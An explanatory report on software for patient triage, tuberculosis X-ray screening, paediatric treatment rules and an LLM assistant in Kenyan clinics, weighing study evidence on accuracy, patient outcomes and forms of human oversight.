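# Algorithmic triage and outbreak prediction where clinicians are scarce: benefits, failures and human oversight

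## What do these systems do, and why are they wanted where clinicians are scarce?

Algorithmic triage uses software to sort patients by how urgently they need care. Outbreak prediction uses software to spot an epidemic early, or to forecast where and when one will grow. Health ministries, hospitals and aid programmes use both, along with related software that allocates staff time, beds and medicines. These tools range in complexity from checklists on a phone to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language. Interest in all of them is strong in countries where a sick person is unlikely to see a doctor.

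### The shortage, and who works in place of doctors

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Health and care workforce* (2024) estimated that the world was short of 14.7 million health workers in 2023 and projected a shortage of 11.1 million by 2030, about half of it in Africa. A WHO report of September 2026 keeps the 2030 projection, according to Anews' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026). High-income countries have one doctor, nurse, midwife, dentist or pharmacist for every 64 people, while low-income countries have one for every 621.

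A much larger shortfall, 34.4 million, appears in work by the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study. Its size depends on the benchmark. The collaborators estimated the lowest staffing at which countries have managed to score 80 out of 100 on an index of health coverage, then counted how far every country fell below it. For doctors that minimum is 23.8 per 10,000 people. The same study gives these densities for 2023:

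| Workers per 10,000 people | Doctors | Nurses | Community health workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 121.8 | 0.1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 23.1 | 41.6 | 10.8 |
| South Asia | 10.0 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 18.5 |

Community health workers have brief training, give basic care near people's homes and refer patients who need more. They are far more common in poorer regions than in rich ones, and in South Asia they outnumber doctors. African Union ministers want two million of them at work by 2030, according to allAfrica's *African Leaders Call to Scale Up Health Workforce* (2026).

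Clinical officers are mid-level practitioners who rank between community health workers and doctors. In Kenya, they complete a three-year diploma and often deliver primary care, frequently with no senior colleague to consult, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Kenya has only about 200 family physicians for over 54 million people (Linley, 2024, *Family Health Clinical Officers*). In Malawi, every district has at least two doctors, but administration takes up most of their time. Clinical officers, and medical assistants with two years of training, provide most of the primary care there, according to *Improving healthcare delivery at a district hospital through teaching interns*. The arrangement is common but not universal. *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health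 systems* reports that Uganda has over 13,600 registered clinical officers, while Nigeria has yet to introduce the role.

Clinicians are scarce partly because health systems do not employ all the people already trained. Africa had an estimated 943,000 unemployed health workers in 2024 while it employed only 46% of the workforce it needed, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026). WHO estimates that closing the gap would cost roughly US$4 more per person per year. Software does not fix this budget problem. If a ministry buys a triage tool because it cannot pay the nurses it has already trained, the tool should be judged against what the same money would achieve if spent on their salaries.

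The stronger argument for software concerns the quality of care. WHO reports that health workers in the region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases. Published accounts differ on how many patients are then treated appropriately. WHO says 40% of the correctly diagnosed cases, which would be about a quarter of all cases. Larbie (2026), reporting in *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* from the forum in Accra where WHO launched the findings, gives 40% of all patients, and 27% for complex cases with several conditions. By either account, care could be much better for people who have already reached a clinic. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur in people who had already made contact with the health system.

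*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) describes rural nurses who may each see more than 70 patients a day with few diagnostic tests and incomplete records. It argues that software could guide a nurse through danger signs, draft the notes and let one supervisor support more staff, but concedes that a prediction which supports no action only adds to the workload. The paper is a fair account of what people hope these systems will do, but it is a comment that is not backed by a trial, and two of its four authors work for the Gates Foundation.

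### Three tasks

Ranking patients is the most familiar task. The system takes what a health worker can record about one person in a few minutes: age, symptoms, temperature, pulse, breathing rate, perhaps an X-ray or a free-text note. It returns a category such as "emergency" or "can wait", or a score for ordering the queue. A triage nurse or clinical officer uses the result to decide whom to see next. In a village, a community health worker uses it to decide whether to send someone to hospital. With a phone service, the patient or a parent acts on it.

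Systems that allocate resources work with groups of clinics or patients. The input might be each clinic's stock of a medicine, its past attendance and the population around it, or a list of patients with their risk scores. The output is a quantity, a schedule or a shortlist, such as the number of malaria treatments to send to a clinic or the forty mothers to visit at home this week. A district manager, pharmacist or programme supervisor acts on it. Because the total is fixed, an error that gives one clinic too much leaves less for others.

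Outbreak detection and forecasting software analyses reports about a place over time, such as weekly case counts, laboratory results, news stories or rainfall. Detection software alerts staff that something unusual is already happening in a district. Forecasting software estimates the number of cases in the coming weeks or months, ideally with a range, using methods that run from extrapolating past seasons to modelling climate and transmission. A surveillance officer or ministry epidemiologist then decides whether to send investigators, order vaccine or do nothing. The lead time is the interval between the warning and the event, and a warning is of little use if supplies take longer than that to arrive.

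### Four kinds of software

The oldest systems use fixed rules, which experts write in advance and the program applies in order. A well-known source of such rules is WHO's Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a set of charts for treating young children. Under its rules, a child under five who has convulsions or cannot drink needs urgent referral, and a child of two to eleven months who takes 50 or more breaths a minute has fast breathing, a sign of pneumonia. A health worker can trace any output back to the rule that produced it, but a rule covers only what its writers foresaw. Agweyu and colleagues report that rule-based tools inside electronic records have improved adherence to protocols, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routines limited their effect.

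To build a statistical risk score, researchers use records of past patients with known outcomes to estimate how much weight each sign should have in predicting a bad outcome. In the most common form, logistic regression, the program adds up the weights to get a sum s and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the sum starts at −5, low blood oxygen adds 2 and confusion adds 1.5. A patient with neither sign has a 0.7% probability of death, and a patient with both has an 18% probability. Newer machine-learning methods let the weights interact in more complicated ways but are somewhat less transparent. All of these methods depend on new patients resembling those in the records, and the problem when they don't is called dataset shift.

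Image readers are neural networks that take a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and return a number for how strongly it resembles pictures of diseased patients. During training, developers feed the network many labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights until its numbers match the labels. If the labels are radiologists' opinions, the network will tend to reproduce the radiologists' mistakes, which training on laboratory results can avoid. Such software is attractive to clinics that have an X-ray machine but nobody trained to read the films.

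LLMs accept ordinary notes in whatever order a clinician types them and return text, such as possible diagnoses, a question the clinician left out, or a next step. AI Consult, the assistant that Agweyu and colleagues tested in a trial with Kenyan clinical officers, works this way inside the electronic record. This flexibility addresses the main complaint against fixed rules. But most of the training text comes from rich countries, so the advice may fit local diseases and drug supplies badly, and an LLM can produce fluent but false statements. Brey and colleagues favour a hybrid in which an LLM handles the conversation and rules derived from guidelines constrain the advice. Advice in prose often carries no probability, and without one a clinic has no simple threshold to adjust when it wants fewer alarms.

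### What "accurate" means

A triage tool flags some patients as urgent. Its sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of other patients it leaves unflagged. If 1,000 patients arrive at a clinic and 20 are critically ill, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 18 of the 20 and leave 882 of the other 980 unflagged.

| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
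|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 18 are true, a positive predictive value of about 16%. A nurse who sees 70 patients a day would get about eight flags daily, of which about one would be true, and the tool would miss a critically ill patient roughly every seven working days.

The low figure results from the rarity of critical illness, not from a badly built tool, since 10% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. In a hospital emergency room where 200 of every 1,000 patients are critically ill, the same tool would produce 180 true flags and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. A buyer therefore learns little from a tool's sensitivity and specificity without also knowing how common the condition is where the tool will be used. This matters even more for outbreak prediction,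 because most districts have no outbreak in most weeks.

Most tools compute a score and flag everyone above an alert threshold, so whoever sets the threshold trades missed patients against false alarms. If a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to, say, 97%, the clinic gets 16 true flags and about 29 false ones. More than a third of flags are now correct, but the tool misses four critically ill patients instead of two.

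Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a tool's predicted probabilities match the frequencies observed later. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk will turn out to be critically ill. If its average prediction over the 1,000 patients is 6%, it implies 60 critical cases where there are 20. The tool may still rank patients perfectly, so the error doesn't affect a nurse who only needs to know whom to see first, but a manager who adds up the probabilities to decide how many beds to order will order three times as many as needed.

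### Why the two errors cost different amounts

Under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, harms that patient, whose treatable illness can become untreatable while they wait. Over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are, delays everyone else in the queue and adds to the staff's work. Agweyu and colleagues recorded a median consultation of 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics. If each of the 98 false flags in the example led to one extra consultation of that length, they would take up about 18 hours of clinical time. A needless referral can also mean a day of travel and a day's lost wages for a rural family.

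Decision theory gives a rough way to weigh missed patients against false alarms. If missing a critical patient is k times as bad as a false alarm, and a flag reliably prevents the harm, it is worth flagging anyone whose probability of critical illness exceeds 1/(k + 1). With k at 20, the threshold is about 5%, so flags that are right 16% of the time are worthwhile. If a staff shortage makes each false alarm twice as harmful, k drops to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. A clinic with one nurse may therefore need a higher threshold than a well-staffed hospital, even if their patients are identical.

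The formula treats the errors as independent, but they are not when the queue is long. Past a certain point, over-triage causes the delays the tool was meant to prevent. If a tool marks half the waiting room as urgent, for example, the urgent patients wait nearly as long as they would without triage.

### Forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean any of four arrangements, and they differ in when a person steps in and what happens if nobody does.

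One option is to require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a clinical officer reads the suggested treatment and decides whether to prescribe it. In theory this offers the most protection, but it also needs the most attention, because someone has to consider all 1,000 patients.

When a person has the power to override the software, its output stands unless they change it. A nurse may move a patient up the queue, but if the nurse is busy, the computed order holds. The two arrangements can look alike on a screen, but they differ in what happens by default. Brey and colleagues want systems to communicate uncertainty and allow override. They warn that without training and defined accountability, a tool can shift liability onto workers who are already under strain.

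A senior clinician can later review a sample of past cases to check whether the outputs were right. This requires an audit trail, a stored record of what the tool received and returned and what the staff then did. The review comes too late for most of the patients in the sample, but it can reveal a pattern of error that no single consultation would. What it finds depends heavily on which cases are sampled. In the example, a reviewer who looks only at flagged records will never find the two missed patients, and one who draws 100 of the 884 unflagged records at random has only about one chance in five of finding at least one of them.

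Authority to switch a system off belongs to someone above the individual clinician, such as a hospital director or a ministry. A clinical officer who can dismiss a single alert usually has no say in whether the alerts continue. To use this authority, the director or ministry needs regular error figures, a level of error agreed beforehand at which the system stops, and a paper procedure that staff still remember how to follow.

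## How do triage algorithms decide who is seen first, and how often are they right?

Hospitals and clinics rank patients with tools that range from paper charts to software that reads X-rays. Researchers usually begin by testing a tool on stored data, comparing its ratings with what happened to patients whose clinicians never saw the ratings. Live use is a harder test, because busy staff take the measurements and equipment fails. Showing that patients do better is harder still, because a correct urgent rating doesn't help a child who needs antibiotics if the pharmacy has run out. The main studies of four tools cover these steps unevenly.

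| Tool | What it does | Stored data | Live use | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African Triage Scale | Paper chart that sorts patients into coloured queues | Written test cases | Audits of hospital charts | Treatment times, with no comparison group |
| Smart Triage | Equation on a tablet that estimates a sick child's risk | Six hospitals in Uganda and Kenya | Accuracy not reported | Rollouts with weak controls or none |
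| Computer-aided detection | Scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis | Archived films in Zambia | Screening in Uganda and Mozambique | Not measured in these studies |
| ePOCT+ | Rules on a tablet for treating sick children | None in the main trials | Observed consultations in Tanzania | Randomised trial in Tanzania, non-randomised trial in Rwanda |

### Paper rules

With the South African Triage Scale, a nurse scores a patient's vital signs, adds up the points, checks a list of danger signs and puts the patient in a red, orange, yellow or green queue, with red the most urgent. The review *Quality Improvement Initiatives in Pediatric Emergency Care in Low‐Resource Settings* reports that the scale had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 38% at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Staff using the scale therefore over-triaged 62% of non-urgent patients, down from 71% before the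 hospital trained them in it. The review also describes an emergency centre in Durban where nurses over-triaged 67% and under-triaged 14%, and only 48% of patients received treatment within the recommended time.

Whether such rates are acceptable depends on the limits used. In 2012, a district hospital in Somaliland had an over-triage rate of 40% and an under-triage rate of 9%. *Providing emergency care and assessing a patient triage system* reports these rates as acceptable, against limits of 50% and 10%, but they exceed the limits of 35% and 5% in *A descriptive study of demographics, triage allocations and patient outcomes*, a study from Pretoria. Rates from different hospitals are only roughly comparable because some studies divide by all non-urgent patients and others by all patients rated urgent.

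Meyer, Meyer and Gaunt (2020), in *A response to an inaccurate interpretation*, defend the scale's false alarms as necessary for sensitivity. They argue that some fairly well patients must end up in the red or orange queue if no acutely ill patient is to wait for hours in the green one. A tool with better information could in principle reduce both false alarms and missed cases, which is the main reason to try software.

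The accuracy of paper rules also depends on who applies them. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* reports that senior medical students and junior doctors who used the scale on written cases under-triaged about 80% of the emergencies. But in the Nairobi study, health workers' ratings of written cases were within one level of the experts' 97% of the time.

### Smart Triage: from nine measurements to a risk

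Smart Triage estimates how likely a sick child is to need a hospital bed. Mawji, Li and colleagues (*Smart triage*, 2022) built it from the records of 1,612 children who came to Jinja Regional Referral Hospital in eastern Uganda between April 2020 and March 2021. They started with 63 candidate measurements, ran an automatic selection procedure on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and kept the measurements it chose in at least 80% of the resamples.

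Nine remained. A health worker enters the child's age and measures heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen and the circumference of the upper arm, which is small in malnourished children. The other four are yes-or-no questions: whether the child is pale, has swelling (oedema) or is struggling to breathe, and whether the parent thinks the child is sicker than in the past and needs admission. The equation is a logistic regression, and the sum s that it converts to a probability is:

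s = −32.888 + 0.252 × √age + 0.016 × heart rate + 0.819 × temperature − 0.022 × arm circumference + 0.048 × oxygen term + 1.793 if the parent is concerned + 1.012 if breathing is difficult + 1.814 if there is oedema + 1.506 if the child is pale

Age is in months, temperature in degrees Celsius and arm circumference in millimetres. The oxygen term is a transformed oximeter reading that rises as blood oxygen falls, so an oximeter that reads too high on dark skin would lower the estimated risk.

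For a child of 25 months with a temperature of 37°C, a pulse of 130, an oxygen saturation of 97%, an arm circumference of 145 mm and none of the yes-or-no signs, the sum is about −2.86 and the risk is 5%. If the temperature is 39°C and everything else is unchanged, the risk rises to 23%. If the parent also answers yes to the question about admission, it rises to 64%.

Mawji and colleagues used two cut-offs to sort children into three groups by risk. They set the lower one at 8%, so that at least 90% of the children who needed admission would score above it, and the upper one at 40%, so that at least 90% of the children who did not need admission would score below it. A fever moves the imaginary child from non-urgent to priority, and one answer from a parent moves the child from priority to emergency. "Needed admission" means that a child stayed at least 24 hours, or returned and was admitted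 within 48 hours. The real children in Jinja were divided as follows.

| | Non-urgent (up to 8%) | Priority (8% to 40%) | Emergency (over 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 666 | 628 | 318 |
| Needed admission | 34 (5%) | 110 (18%) | 220 (69%) |
| Died | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a tool ranks patients. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Smart Triage had an AUC of 0.86 in Jinja.

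One weakness is that the equation predicts admission rather than death, because eleven deaths are too few to fit nine weights to. Admission is a clinician's decision, so the equation reproduces the judgement of Jinja's clinicians, including any tendency to send some sick children home. The question to parents also mentions admission, so some of its large weight may reflect parents who press for a bed and get one.

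### The same equation at other hospitals

*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) applied the equation unchanged to about 5,000 children at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu, where most admissions were for pneumonia rather than malaria. The AUC was 0.83 at Mbagathi and 0.78 at Kiambu, so the equation still ranked children by risk fairly well, but the risks it predicted were far too high. Only 8.9% of children at Mbagathi and 4.5% at Kiambu had the outcome, compared with 22.6% in Jinja. About 30% of the children it rated as emergencies needed admission, compared with 69% in Jinja. At Kiambu, it also rated 21 of the 112 children who had the outcome as non-urgent. These figures exclude the very sickest children, who needed treatment within 15 minutes of arrival, although staff would probably recognise most of them without software.

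To correct the probabilities, Kigo and colleagues lowered the constant at the start of the equation until the average predicted risk matched the observed rate. At Mbagathi, the constant went from −32.888 to −34.393, which divides every child's odds by about 4.5. A child at the old 40% cut-off then has a risk of about 13%, which they chose as the new emergency cut-off. The emergency group hardly changed, from 463 children to 458, so the correction helped with planning beds but not with ordering the queue. At Kiambu, they set the new emergency cut-off at 10.8%, which is in effect lower than the old one, and the share of children with the outcome who were placed in the emergency group rose from 37% to 46%.

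The equation's poor performance in newborns is a more serious problem. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, combined data from the two Kenyan hospitals and three more in Uganda. The AUC was 0.81 for all 11,595 children under five but only 0.62 for the 404 under a month old, and at the lower cut-off the equation missed about a third of the newborns who had the outcome. The Jinja data included only 80 newborns, whose infections and physiology differ from those of older children. A low temperature also lowers the predicted risk, although a newborn with a severe infection may be cold. Zhang and colleagues refitted the weights for newborns and got an AUC of 0.83, but they tested the new weights by cross-validation on the same group of newborns, so the weights still need to be tested at another hospital.

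Whether the equation beats good paper rules is less clear. The WHO chart for the same job, Emergency Triage Assessment and Treatment (ETAT), lists danger signs that affect the airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, along with severe dehydration. *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment* (Kamau, Kigo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in 5,618 Kenyan children. In the version of Smart Triage it used, certain danger signs, such as convulsions or an oxygen saturation below 90%, make a child an emergency whatever the equation's result. Of the 49 children who died, this combination of equation and danger signs rated 39 as emergencies and ETAT rated 25.

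The combination classified 1,163 children as emergencies, compared with 513 for ETAT, or about 46 extra emergencies for each additional child it flagged who later died. Without the added danger signs, the equation classified only 25 of the 49 children who died as emergencies, the same number as ETAT. The results suggest that the two methods identify partly different children and work better together. They don't show that the equation is better than ETAT. A fairer test would have both methods classify the same number of children as emergencies.

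In all of these studies, research nurses took the measurements and clinicians decided on admission independently. Ordinary staff may measure less carefully. Once a hospital shows the triage colour to its clinicians, admission is also no longer an independent check on accuracy, because a red label may itself lead them to admit the patient.

### What happened when hospitals adopted it

In *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children*, Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital that adopted the tool and one comparison hospital in each country. At the adopting hospitals, Mbagathi and Jinja, triage staff gave each family a red, yellow or green lanyard with a Bluetooth tag that tracked the child through the building. The hospitals also trained staff, reorganised queues and studied weekly reports on waiting times. The main outcome was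 the time from arrival to intravenous antimicrobials, which treat severe infection.

At Mbagathi, the trend line for waiting time fell from 171 to 73 minutes during the rollout, but the median wait was 115 minutes before the rollout and 123 minutes during it. Waits had jumped by 74 minutes between the two phases, which Ansermino and colleagues attribute to staff shortages and turnover around the December holidays, so much of the later fall was a recovery. Still, while Mbagathi recovered, the trend at Kiambu, the comparison hospital, rose from 239 to 289 minutes. In Uganda, the trend at Jinja rose from 234 to 246 minutes, with no lasting gain over the comparison hospital.

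Deaths within seven days fell at both adopting hospitals, from 29 of 2,856 children to 10 of 3,428 at Mbagathi and from 11 of 1,408 to 4 of 1,903 at Jinja. Ansermino and colleagues describe the fall at Mbagathi, in Kenya, as 25%, but the fall calculated from their counts is 71%. The lower figure seems to come from a table that swaps the percentages for the two Kenyan hospitals. It is hard to credit triage with a fall that large when median treatment times barely changed. Admissions and the use of intravenous antimicrobials also dropped by nearly half at Mbagathi, possibly because the children who came during the rollout were less ill. Ansermino and colleagues rightly ask readers to treat the mortality result with caution.

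*Cost-effectiveness analysis of Smart Triage, a data-driven pediatric sepsis triage platform*, a study from eastern Uganda, reports that only 0.7% of children received the full set of sepsis treatments on time, both before and after the rollout. The numbers of children nearly match those from Jinja, so the study probably covers the same patients and is not an independent trial.

The most encouraging figures come from Holy Innocents Children's Hospital, a private non-profit hospital in Mbarara, Uganda. *Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform* (Goertzen, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five years of the hospital's use of Smart Triage, during which 121,521 children came to the outpatient department. The median time to antimicrobials fell from 78 to 54 minutes, and inpatient mortality fell from 5.1% to 2.6%. But over the same period, the hospital went from two to four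 nurses per shift, hired two more physicians and began giving the first dose before admission instead of on the ward. There was no comparison hospital, so the software's contribution is unknown. The hospital kept using Smart Triage after the feasibility trial ended, and by October 2023 its staff were triaging 91% of arrivals.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Computer-aided detection software scores each chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. If the score is above a threshold, staff ask the person for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests with Xpert, a machine that detects the bacterium's DNA. A positive result normally leads to treatment.

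*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, a study from Manila, notes that WHO recommends chest X-rays for both TB screening and diagnosis. WHO's 2021 screening guidelines also allow programmes to use computer-aided detection software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The study cites evaluations in which the software did about as well as human readers.

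Thresholds vary widely. A Ugandan programme that screened people regardless of symptoms asked anyone who scored above 0.1 for a sputum sample, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that Mozambique's national threshold is 0.5.

Each site has good reasons to choose its own threshold. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at a given threshold, and 1,000 people are screened. In a community where 10 of them have tuberculosis, the laboratory must run 306 sputum tests to find nine cases. In a clinic where 150 have it, 390 tests find 135 cases. A district that can afford only 100 tests has to screen fewer people or raise the threshold and miss more cases. Different products, and even different versions of one product,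 can also give the same X-ray different scores, so a threshold that works for one may not suit another.

Setting the threshold well is hard because programmes rarely test people with low scores. Any tuberculosis among them goes uncounted, which makes the software look more sensitive than it is. To account for this, the Ugandan researchers calculated accuracy under different assumptions. They also compared a single threshold with separate ones by age and sex. Xpert is not always decisive either, because some samples contain so little bacterial DNA that the result is only a "trace". In *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis among adults*, researchers in Uganda and South Africa followed patients with trace results for up to three months, using repeat tests and cultures.

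The software does worst in some of the people at greatest risk. At a clinic for advanced HIV in Maputo, 116 of 238 patients whose X-rays the software analysed in 2023 and 2024 were diagnosed with tuberculosis. At the national threshold the software flagged only 58 of them, a sensitivity of 50%, with a specificity of 92%. Among the 143 patients whose images it scored as normal, 43 (30%) had tuberculosis. These figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because some of the diagnoses had no laboratory confirmation and clinicians may have taken the score into account when they made them.

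People with tuberculosis and advanced HIV have fewer of the lung cavities that make tuberculosis easy to see. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* cites a study in which CAD4TB and qXR were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while a third product, Lunit, showed no statistically significant drop. According to the review, clinicians who still suspect tuberculosis should not rule it out because of a low score.

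Old scars from tuberculosis can look like active disease and cause false alarms in people who have had it before, and such patients are common in some clinics. *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the InferRead software on 1,890 stored X-rays, and 24% of the people had a history of the disease. The researchers picked the threshold that gave the sensitivity WHO asks of a screening test. Because this fixes the sensitivity in advance, a buyer should look at the specificity, preferably among former patients. There is less evidence for children, and neither the Ugandan nor the Zambian study enrolled anyone under 15.

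### ePOCT+: rules for treating sick children

The strongest evidence of a change in care comes from ePOCT+, software that guides a health worker through a consultation with a sick child rather than ranking the queue. It runs on a tablet and prompts the health worker to enter symptoms and signs and to do tests when its rules require them. It then proposes diagnoses and treatments, which the health worker can reject. The tests include an oximeter reading, haemoglobin and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that helps to show whether a child needs antibiotics. The main aim was to reduce the overuse of antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria, without leaving sick children untreated.

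Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomised 40 primary care facilities in Tanzania, half to the ePOCT+ algorithm and half to usual care, and enrolled 44,306 consultations with children under 15. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23% of consultations with the tool and 70% under usual care. By day seven, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% under usual care had not improved or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. The trial's safety test required the upper limit of the confidence interval for the relative increase in these failures to be below 30%, and it was 10%. There were nine deaths in the ePOCT+ group and 11 under usual care.

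These figures cover only consultations that followed the protocol, and health workers used the tool in 76% of consultations at their facilities. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, assuming pessimistically that every child treated outside the protocol received an antibiotic. The gap shrank from 46 to 34 percentage points, which is still large.

Researchers also sat in on 225 consultations in each group. Health workers with ePOCT+ checked 46% of the important signs and those without it checked 26%, according to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*. The observers recorded antibiotic prescriptions in 37% of the ePOCT+ consultations, compared with the 23% that health workers had recorded on their tablets. The samples differ, since the observers watched only children aged two months to five years, but the gap is a reason to be somewhat cautious about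 self-reported prescribing. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, which reports the observation study, included only 22 health workers with the tool and 17 without.

The trial tested a package that also included new tests, mentoring and comparisons of prescribing between facilities, so it cannot isolate the effect of the software. Tan and colleagues note that digital guidance in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced antibiotic use much less or not at all. An earlier trial in Dar es Salaam helps explain why the results differ. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* compared e-POCT, the forerunner of ePOCT+, with an electronic algorithm based on WHO's standard childhood guidelines. Antibiotic use was 11% with e-POCT and 30% with the other algorithm, and e-POCT had 43% fewer treatment failures.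 Both groups had electronic guidance, so the difference must have come from the rules and the extra tests.

Rwanda's results are similar for antibiotics but less reassuring about safety. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, a non-randomised study, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) introduced ePOCT+ at 16 health centres and compared them for five months with 16 others, which then adopted it too. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations with the tool and 70.5% without it. If every consultation without a completed record ended in an antibiotic prescription, those figures would be 43% and 80%. Treatment failures stayed within the same 30% margin. However, severe outcomes, nearly all of them unplanned hospital stays, were 1.9 times as likely in the ePOCT+ centres.

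Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that those centres had sicker patients from the start, because they found no significant difference when they compared the second group of centres before and after adoption. That is plausible, but the before-and-after estimate was also above one, at 1.6 (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.9), so the data are compatible with both no harm and a considerable increase.

Health workers kept using the tool throughout the trial. In the first group of centres, they completed 75% of consultations on the tablet in both months one to five and months six to ten, and their prescribing rose only slightly, to 28%. The second group completed 64% of consultations on the tablet. During this time, the project was still paying for test supplies and sending mentors. The Rwandan team amended its protocol in 2023 to allow routine use, but the trial's data end in April of that year, so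 they don't show whether health workers kept to the rules once that support stopped.

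## Do language-model assistants improve care in clinics without doctors?

ePOCT+ covers only sick children, whereas an LLM assistant can comment on any patient. The best evidence on whether such comments help comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 round-the-clock clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day. In two large studies of Penda's assistant, AI Consult, clinicians who had the tool wrote better records and, according to doctors who read those records, made better decisions. Neither study showed that their patients recovered any better.

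### How AI Consult works

Penda tried simpler software first. From 2019, decision trees in its electronic record reminded clinicians how to manage some common conditions. Together with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But the trees covered few conditions. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

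The next version, launched in January 2025, runs automatically. It monitors five parts of the record: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. When a clinical officer finishes typing in one of them and clicks elsewhere, the system sends the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's accompanying instructions describe the setting, summarise the relevant guidelines, and define three levels of severity with worked examples of each. The model returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

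Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then leave the entry as it was or change it, in which case the system sends it to the model again. In one case, a two-year-old with vomiting had a blood test that showed anaemia, but the officer recorded only tonsillitis. After seeing a red flag about the anaemia, the officer added it to the diagnosis.

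Penda took several attempts to work out when to call the model. It first tried doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

The model has no cut-off to adjust, so Penda's staff reduce false alarms by rewriting its instructions. In early tests, it raised too many red flags about gaps in patients' histories, and Penda asked for more leniency. Prose instructions can also contradict each other. The published prompt for vital signs classes a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate as yellow in one place and red in another. A programmer writing fixed rules would have to choose one, but an LLM will return either colour without anyone having made that choice.

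### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the visits for the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. The main results cover visits from March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda fixed faults in it.

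To count errors, 108 doctors (29 from Kenya) read the records of 5,666 visits selected at random from the whole period. They did not know that the study involved a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For example, prescribing an antibiotic with no documented reason scored 1.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
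|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. They found a diagnostic error in about 35% and 29% of visits, respectively, so most errors of both kinds still occurred with the tool.

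The doctors judged records, which are an imperfect guide to care. If an officer checks a feverish child for a stiff neck but doesn't write it down, the doctors will count the check as missed. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better note-keeping. Better note-keeping explains less well why the doctors also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group.

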